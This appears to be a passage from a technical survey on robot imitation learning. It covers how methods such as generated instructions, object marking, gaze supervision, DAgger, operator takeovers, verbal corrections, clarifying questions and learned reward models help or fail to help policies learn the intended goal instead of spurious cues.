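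*PerturBot* (2026) similarly adds decoys away from the path of the grasp, which can stop a policy from going for whatever stands out in the wrist camera's image. The correct action stays the same, so nobody has to record a new one. Generated images have their own difficulties, and *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to combine them with real data.

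### Several instructions for one image

As RoboFollow showed, a policy learns to use its instructions if each scene comes with many tasks. Lian and colleagues call collecting such ambiguous scenes the long-term, fundamental solution, and see a changed training loss, like that of LangForce, as a way to make better use of existing recordings. But a robot can do only one thing at a time, so a recording contains only one action for each image. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate the others. For a wheeled robot, their method has four steps:

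1. A program divides each recording at the points where the robot turned and labels each piece with one of six simple commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. The researchers train a small policy to follow these commands. It can't easily learn to ignore them, because the labels come directly from the robot's movements.
3. At each dividing point, a vision-language model looks at the image and suggests other things the robot could have done there, such as going to a door on the left. It matches each suggestion with a simple command.
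4. The small policy turns that command into eight steps of movement. The old image, the new instruction and the new movement become a training example for a VLA.

The researchers use a lower bound to explain why this should help. If $c$ is the simple command that describes the action $a$, the information that $a$ and the instruction $\ell$ share beyond the image $o$ satisfies

$$I(\ell;a\mid o)\ge H(c\mid o)-H(c\mid \ell,o).$$

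If the recordings show only "go forward" at a certain junction, the right-hand side is 0. If they also include an instruction that requires a left turn and another that requires a right turn, and all three are equally common, the uncertainty about the command rises to $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits. The instruction removes all of this uncertainty, so it provides at least 1.58 bits about the action that the image doesn't.

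That calculation depends on the actions matching their instructions, and many didn't. Eleven people judged 440 labels and found that about 70% of the new instructions were accurate, as were about 60% of the machine-written descriptions of what the robot had actually done. A common fault was that the generated movement would probably have ended in a collision.

Even so, the VLA followed instructions much better than an identical model trained without the generated examples. The table compares the two on 27 instructions, with five attempts at each.

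| Type of instruction | With generated examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Go to a place described relative to something else | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |

The improvement wasn't uniform. When told to go to the left or right of a pillar, the model without generated examples succeeded in all ten attempts, and the model with them succeeded in two.

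Glossop and colleagues also generated 500,000 examples from the 60,000 recordings in Bridge and tested the resulting policy on a real arm. With other objects on the table, it succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts, compared with 19 for the ordinary policy. Without other objects, it succeeded 35 times and the ordinary policy 32. We would expect this pattern if the gain came from following instructions, because a policy can infer the task from an uncluttered table without them.

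On the cluttered table, the ordinary policy put a mushroom on a plate in 8 of 10 attempts, but never put it in a pot or on a cloth. The new policy succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with the plate, 8 of 10 with the pot and 2 of 10 with the cloth. A policy that favored the plate whatever the instruction would produce the same pattern as the ordinary policy, so some of the ordinary policy's successes may have been luck.

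The method generates new actions but no new images, so once the robot starts one of the generated movements, it may see things that aren't in any training example. Glossop and colleagues suggest this is one reason the wheeled robot's success rate fell from 63% to about 40% when a person walked in front of it. The robot often avoided the person but didn't return to its task.

This method keeps the image the same while the correct action changes, so no visual cue can predict the action by itself, and the engineer doesn't have to identify false cues. However, it may not prevent the robot from learning a shortcut based on the instruction.

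*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* introduces ECT, a method for that problem that keeps the instruction the same and changes the scene so that a different action is correct. The researchers replay the constructed demonstrations to check that they succeed, and train on the alternatives for each instruction together. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) changes the instruction instead and uses real demonstrations of the skill it calls for, so no actions have to be generated.

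### Objects that the teacher marks

A teacher usually knows why they moved the robot as they did, so another solution is to ask them. Dai and colleagues have the teacher stick small printed markers on the objects that matter and talk while demonstrating. For example, the teacher might mark the cup and say "pick up the cup".

The robot's camera tracks the markers, and software finds the objects that the teacher marked or mentioned. The software blacks out the rest of the image and paints over the markers, so the robot won't depend on seeing them later. In the first of two training phases, one network compresses the blacked-out image into a short list of features, and a second network predicts the teacher's action from those features. Some of the features also have to match the markers' positions.

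A working robot has no teacher to black out its images, so the second phase trains another network $g$ to produce the same features from the full image. With $f$ for the network from the first phase, $o'$ for the blacked-out image and $o$ for the full one, it minimizes

$$\lVert f(o')-g(o)\rVert^2.$$

The bowl disappears from the images in the first phase, so the policy can't use it, but the bowl returns in the second phase. If it always stands 20 cm to the left of the cup, $g$ can work out the cup's position from the bowl with no error, and the ambiguity returns. Dai and colleagues partly address this with optional extra scenes in which the teacher marks the objects but doesn't demonstrate anything. If the bowl stands elsewhere in some of these scenes, $g$ can get the right features only from the cup. Moving the bowl and marking the cup takes much less effort than another demonstration.

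The researchers tested the method on a real arm with four tasks that contained deliberate false cues. During training, for example, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a tomato can was always present when it had to stir vegetables. The researchers gave 10 demonstrations of pressing the button and 20 of each of the other tasks. The false cues no longer applied in the tests, and in three of the tasks the target was sometimes in a new place.

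The method did better on all four tasks than an approach that combines images with language and one that received cut-out images of the relevant objects. The cut-out approach succeeded less than 15% of the time. It also received the whole image, and it had to pick out the objects while the robot was running, which it often failed to do once the gripper touched them.

Dai and colleagues also asked ten people to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, people gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 when they also used markers and speech. The researchers then trained one policy on 15 ordinary demonstrations and another on 13 marked ones, two sets that took the same time to record. The policy trained with markers succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for the one cloned from ordinary demonstrations.

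Much of that difference seems to come from skill in handling objects. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned robot failed to pick it up in 48% of test scenes, compared with 15% for the other robot. Having the exact locations of the important objects probably made the other robot's movements more precise. The tests with deliberate false cues are therefore better evidence that marking helps a robot learn the right goal.

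This method doesn't require anyone to know the false cue in advance, but the teacher has to identify everything that matters. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one. If a teacher forgot to mention the coffee machine, the software would black it out.

### Where the teacher looks

Teachers also show what matters by where they look. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's eye movements during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator. They turned the recordings into a map $g$ for each image, with high values where the person was looking and lower values where the person looked just before and just after. They included these earlier and later gaze points because people remember what they have seen and often look at objects before they become important.

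The policy has a map $m(o)$ of its own, which shows how strongly its image network responds to each part of the image. Training adds a penalty for differences between the two maps:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\lVert m(o)-g\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}$ is the usual cloning loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The robot doesn't need eye-tracking after training.

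Like de Haan and colleagues, the researchers put an indicator of the player's previous action on the screen. Players had no reason to look at it, so the penalty discouraged the policy from responding to that part of the image. Across the 15 games with the indicator, the gaze penalty raised scores by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning. The best of the other methods that added a term to the loss raised them by 12.8%. Adding a second technique that uses gaze to choose which parts of the network's activity to drop during training increased the improvement to 32.7%.

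The benefit varied widely between games, as these average scores show.

| Game | Cloning, no indicator | Cloning, with indicator | Gaze added, with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 506 | 406 | 568 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| UpNDown | 5,662 | 4,270 | 4,274 |

In Seaquest, gaze more than made up for the score lost to the indicator. In Qbert, it recovered less than half of the loss, and in UpNDown almost none. In CARLA, where the researchers chose driving tasks likely to cause causal confusion, gaze improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

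Gaze data can be expensive, but in two games the method still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the data included it. An engineer doesn't have to identify the false cue, as long as people don't look at it. But players sometimes get distracted, and a gaze map shows only a region, so a teacher who looks at the cup will also highlight part of a bowl right beside it. The map also can't show whether the teacher cared about an object's color or its shape. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed to stop a policy from copying past actions that it can infer from several frames. They didn't test it on a robot arm.

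### Random starting states

Engineers can sometimes find a false cue without asking the teacher anything, by controlling how each demonstration begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to cues like the brake light on a dashboard.

Suppose an engineer sets the distance to a pedestrian at random before each drive. In the first frame, the brake light doesn't depend on that distance, because the driver hasn't reacted yet. A moment later, the driver has braked if the pedestrian is close, so the light depends on the distance too. So the engineer can tell the light apart from the real cause of braking only at the start of the drive.

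A network first splits the images into separate features. The algorithm then looks for a part of the starting state, such as the distance to the pedestrian, that passes two tests:

- the feature depends on it in the first frame
- one of the expert's next few actions depends on it

If no part of the starting state passes both tests, the algorithm hides the feature from the policy. It keeps the view of the pedestrian because the distance affects both what the camera shows and whether the driver brakes. It hides the brake light because every part of the starting state fails the first test.

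Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the algorithm almost surely won't hide a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert relies only on information that comes from the underlying state and that the expert's way of responding doesn't change over time. The algorithm can still leave a false cue in place. Unlike the search for causes by de Haan and colleagues, it needs no extra answers from the expert and no score for the robot's attempts.

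The researchers tested the algorithm on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. A mark in the corner of the image showed the expert's last action. Policies trained with the algorithm did much better than those trained by plain cloning. On the pole task, they nearly matched policies trained on images in which a person had covered the mark. A gap remained on the arm task, probably because the network hadn't fully separated the mark from the rest of the image.

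The engineer doesn't have to know which cue is false, but the cue has to be visible and have a feature of its own. That may be hard in a cluttered kitchen. The engineer also has to be able to set and measure the starting state.

Random starts can help even without the algorithm. They spread the demonstrations over more states, which limits compounding error. If the engineer places the bowl and the cup independently, the demonstrations also separate "go to the cup" from "go to the spot beside the bowl", even if nobody had suspected that the robot might rely on the bowl.

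## Corrections given while the robot acts

The methods in the previous section improve the data before the robot runs. Engineers can also let the robot act, see where it goes wrong and collect new data there.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

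1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and the computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also control the robot for some of the steps. Otherwise, a poor first policy may spend its time in states that a better one would never visit.

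Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which a policy disagrees with the expert in the states that the policy itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert acts from then on. Over $T$ steps, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$\text{extra cost}\le uT\varepsilon.$$

With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound up to a constant. In this case, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so a network that can't match the expert in those states will still make mistakes.

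The cost grows in proportion to $T$ only if the expert can recover quickly. Suppose $T=100$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and each step costs at most 1. If the expert can undo any mistake within five steps, $u$ is about 5 and the bound is 0.5, compared with 10 for plain cloning at the same error rate. If the expert can't undo the mistake, such as dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is 10 again.

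The guarantee also applies only to the kinds of scene the policy practiced in. If the bowl is beside the cup in all of them, a policy that goes to the spot beside the bowl can agree with the expert in every state it reaches. DAgger collects new hand positions, but someone still has to vary where the bowl is relative to the cup.

### Takeovers and recoveries

People find it hard to label actions while the robot drives. They steer but the robot doesn't respond, which feels like a delay in the controls and probably makes the labels worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person take full control instead. It also measures how uncertain the policy is and learns a threshold above which a state counts as risky. It did better than DAgger and plain behavioral cloning at simulated and real driving.

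An operator who takes over usually continues the task from wherever the robot got into trouble. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask operators to go back first. Guided by an on-screen heat map, the operator returns the arm to a position common in the demonstrations, then completes the current step. The episode ends there because any later step would start from a state the policy hadn't reached by itself.

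Such returns are rare in ordinary data. In a sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in 3.68% of episodes. They argue that going back is often easier to learn than the step itself, and it lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, at least one of $n$ succeeds with probability

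$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.6$, three attempts raise success from 60% to 94%.

With five hours of data, a real two-armed robot put a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials. Another group's earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75%, but the comparison is loose because the two systems used different robots and networks. In its developers' own tests on this task, the method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations, and it also did better than ordinary takeovers.

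Policies that recovered more often also succeeded more often. This is limited evidence that the recoveries caused the success, because the policies that recovered most came from later rounds and had more training data of every kind. Retrying also helps only if the robot has the right goal. A robot that reaches for the place where the cup used to be will miss it on every retry.

### Practice on real tasks

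The Recap method in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines operator takeovers with reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task many times, an operator sometimes takes over, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

To judge which actions are worth copying, Recap trains a second network, the value function $V$, to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step has a reward of −1, and failure has a large penalty. The advantage of a stretch of $N$ steps compares what happened with what $V$ predicted at the start:

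$$A=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

Suppose $V$ predicts 100 more steps, and after 50 steps it predicts 30 more. The advantage is $-50-30+100=20$, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If the advantage is above a threshold, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns from both kinds of example, and engineers ask it for actions with positive advantage when the robot runs.

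Amin and colleagues always mark an operator's corrections as positive. They don't expect corrections alone to make a robot excellent, because taking over is disruptive and people can't easily correct subtle faults such as slowness. They think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't have tried.

On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, Recap more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The group trained a specialist model for each task, so the results don't show whether practice helps a robot choose between tasks.

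People's judgments can still put a goal into the reward. In a test of whether practice could remove one unwanted habit, people marked a folded T-shirt as a failure if its collar faced down. If they hadn't checked the collar, nothing in the reward would have favored one that faced up.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes fast reinforcement learning for the parts of a job that need the most precision, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw. The company also worked on π0.7 that year, which Ai and colleagues report performs many dexterous tasks as well as fine-tuned specialist models do.

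### Repairing failures with models of human video

A failed attempt shows what the robot did but not what would have worked. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this without an operator by training three networks on about a million samples of human video: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts the result of an action, and a value model that scores how close a scene is to success. The robot then practices by itself for about three hours so the dynamics and value models can adapt to its body.

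Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, works on a recorded failure as follows.

1. It searches the successful attempts for a moment with similar progress and a similar image. If nothing is close enough, it skips this moment of the failure.
2. It generates several candidate actions by mixing what the policy would do in the failed scene with what it would do in the successful one.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each candidate, and the value model scores the result.
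4. The candidate with the highest score replaces the failed action in the training data.

For the mixing, the method combines two directions of change each time the policy refines its plan:

$$v=v_{\text{failed}}+w\,(v_{\text{success}}-v_{\text{failed}}),$$

with $w$ chosen at random between 0.1 and 1. If the failed scene alone would lower the gripper by 2 cm and the successful one by 6 cm, $w=0.5$ gives roughly 4 cm.

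The group gave each policy 25 demonstrations and then two practice rounds of 20 attempts each. The average success rate over seven real tasks rose from 40.0% to 81.0%. Five of the tasks ran on a mobile robot called Stretch, where the success rate rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two. The table shows how much of that gain depended on the corrections. Every row except the first uses the same recorded attempts.

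| Training data for the five Stretch tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 41.3% |
| Practice attempts, no corrections | 62.7% |
| Failed actions replaced by those from the similar success | 58.7% |
| Failed actions replaced by a random candidate | 52.0% |
| Failed actions replaced by the candidate with the best predicted result | 85.3% |

So roughly half of the gain came from the corrections, and bad corrections were worse than none. The researchers also tried candidates directly on the robot from 30 failed states. The robot recovered 19 times with the top-ranked candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest.

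Training on human video seems to have helped. When all three networks learned from DROID instead, at the same scale, the success rate was 61.3%. Replacing only the dynamics and value models with ones trained on human video raised it to 69.3%. The method also raised π0.5's success rate from 62.7% to 88.0%.

Most of this concerns skill, since the failures Chen and colleagues describe include misaligned grasps, reaches that stopped short, collisions and bad placements. All 14 failures close to a successful attempt yielded usable corrections, as did 10 of 15 with larger deviations and even 3 of 8 that no action could have saved. People still had to mark which attempts succeeded, so human video didn't supply the goal.

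### When a correction teaches the goal

Whether a correction teaches skill or the goal depends on the scene in which someone gives it. Suppose the cup stood at 50 cm in every demonstration. The robot may have learned to go to the cup at $c$, to go to its old place, or to do any mixture of the two:

$$x=\lambda c+(1-\lambda)\,50.$$

In the first case, the cup stays at 50. The hand slips to 47, and the operator moves it 3 cm to the right. That movement is correct under both goals, so every value of $\lambda$ still fits. A thousand such corrections could make the robot very accurate at reaching 50 without changing where it goes when the cup moves.

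Suppose the cup is now at 70 cm. The robot moves its hand to 50 cm, and the operator moves it to 70 cm. If the goal were "go to the old place", the hand would not need to move from 50 cm, whereas "go to the cup" would require the 20 cm correction that the operator made. Only $\lambda=1$ fits this correction.

As with rare demonstrations, a few such corrections may have little effect on the average loss. But if engineers draw half of the training examples from them, a policy that always goes to the old place has an average error of 10 cm, which is large enough to affect training. The corrections should also include several new places for the cup. If the cup only moves to 70, the rule "go to 70 when 50 is empty" fits the corrections as well as "go to the cup" does.

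The timing of a correction also matters. If the operator waits until the gripper is over bare counter at 50, the robot could learn to go there first and then to the cup, because no recorded action shows what it should have done at the start. The rule of going back first helps because an operator who returns the arm to its starting position and then reaches for 70 demonstrates the correct reach from the start.

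Automatic corrections could miss this mistake. In the demonstrations, the robot had nearly finished the task when its hand was near 50, so a value function might score the wrong approach as progress. A method that searches for a similar successful attempt could find one with the cup at 50 and steer the new action back there. Neither Amin's group nor Chen's reports a test with a moved target that would show how often this happens.

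### Corrections in words

In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), a person stops the robot and says what it should have done, and a language model uses that correction to choose new actions for the steps before the stop. In one experiment, the policy improved even though the researchers discarded everything the person did after taking control. Detailed directions, such as moving left to grasp the cup, worked better than short remarks. For the robot that heads for 50, this method would correct the steps where the wrong choice began.

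People can also explain in words why they intervened. A movement from 50 to 70 has many possible explanations, and the comment "the cup has moved" rules out most of them. *OopsieRecover* (2026) records each takeover with the person's explanation and the type of correction, and keeps the steps just before the takeover as evidence of what went wrong.

A correction only helps if the robot can follow it. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) uses spoken corrections to train a high-level policy, which chooses instructions for a low-level policy that moves the arms. This training raised success on three long two-armed tasks by 20%, with speech as the only extra supervision. But even with a person correcting it live, the robot did only slightly better than with the trained high-level policy, because the low-level policy was limited in how well it could follow commands.

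In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model monitors a VLA and responds differently to the two kinds of failure. If the robot stalls, the monitoring model first rewords the request, for example to name "the green-handled peeler". After two physical failures at the same step, such as missed grasps, it may take over for a limited time. It may take over sooner if the robot grasps the wrong object. These corrections may save the current attempt, but they don't change the VLA's weights, so it may make the same choice again.

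A robot that succeeds after a spoken correction may not have followed it, since a second attempt might have worked anyway. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* therefore compares corrections with plain retries and with inverted instructions. If an inverted correction helps as much as the right one, the robot isn't using the correction's content.

### Asking what the person wants

Sometimes a request leaves the goal open, and answering a question takes less effort from the person than taking over. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system that chooses between the two. The policy proposes ten plans, a world model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes those results. The vision-language model then estimates how likely each distinct result is to be the one requested, and includes "none of the above" as an option with its own probability.

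The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.3 and the probabilities are 0.50 for the clean bin, 0.45 for the dirty bin and 0.05 for "none", it keeps both bins and asks the person which one they mean. If only one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If only "none" remains, it asks the person to take over. The researchers used 80 practice cases to set the threshold so that the options kept would include all the right ones at least 85% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the descriptions are accurate.

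Asking clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version that never checked its confidence, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials. When the robot put a cup in one of two bins, people controlled it for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under a method that asks for help when several policies disagree. On a block-insertion task, people controlled it for 5% of the steps, only slightly less than the 6% under HG-DAgger.

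Yuan and colleagues call a policy incapable when none of its plans fits the request. The term covers two different faults. It applies to a policy that can't insert a block, and also to one that inserts blocks well but always in the right-hand hole when the user wants the left. It would probably also apply to the robot that heads for the cup's old place, since all ten plans would end over bare counter. Asking for a takeover is right in all three cases, but the correction shows the robot a different target only in the last two.

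Other systems focus on the robot's questions. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), the system chooses questions that people can easily answer and that narrow down the choice between similar objects. In *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asks a robot to put coffee cups back where they originally were, and the planner asks where that was, which the robot could not have learned from training on cups. The planner reached the goal when the user answered, but not when it received a fixed automatic reply.

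A robot may also need to decline a request. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robot agents do so when, for example, someone asks for a red mug that isn't there.

### Rewards that favor the wrong object

A reward can restore some of the information about the goal that the cloning loss leaves out. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in unfamiliar conditions. Reinforcement learning was much better for carrying out movements and moderately better for understanding objects and instructions, and it handled visual changes about as well as fine-tuning did. But as CoinRun showed, even a correct reward can't distinguish between two goals if pursuing either one earns the same amount in every training scene.

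Outside a simulator, there may be no automatic signal of success. Engineers can use a learned reward model, which scores camera images against the instruction, but the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. *RoboReward* (2026) shows a leading vision-language model giving the maximum score to a robot that was still holding an object above its target. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy's predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

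*Robometer* (2026) introduced a reward model meant to avoid such errors. In that paper's reinforcement learning test, the model marked 18 attempts as successes, all correctly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then used the model to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and counted how often the robot opened the upper drawer instead. For comparison, they trained the same policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They later ran the policies on a real arm.

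| Policy | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would see an improvement, and checking the reward model's overall accuracy wouldn't have helped much either. Robometer scored a success above a failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

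Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that keeps a policy close to its starting point. If an outcome $c$ had probability $p_0(c)$ before training and its attempts receive rewards $r$, its new probability is

$$p_\beta(c)\propto p_0(c)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\big],$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the other failures at about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, $\beta=0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. Both replace failures with low scores. The reward model doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for the robot to open it more often.

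Before training, engineers can therefore run the starting policy once, label the outcomes and check whether wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they would replace. This check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the group's main studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%.

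The group's fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its original position, renders new images and has Robometer score those. If the robot opens the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show it closed, so opening it earns nothing. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot no longer stacked the wrong cube at all, and its success rate rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

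The repair needs a simulator and a list of the objects each instruction names. It also didn't remove the wrong choices that the drawer policy already made. In simulation, the rate of wrong choices stayed near its starting level of 14%, as it did when training used the true completion signal, because training mostly turned other failures into successes.
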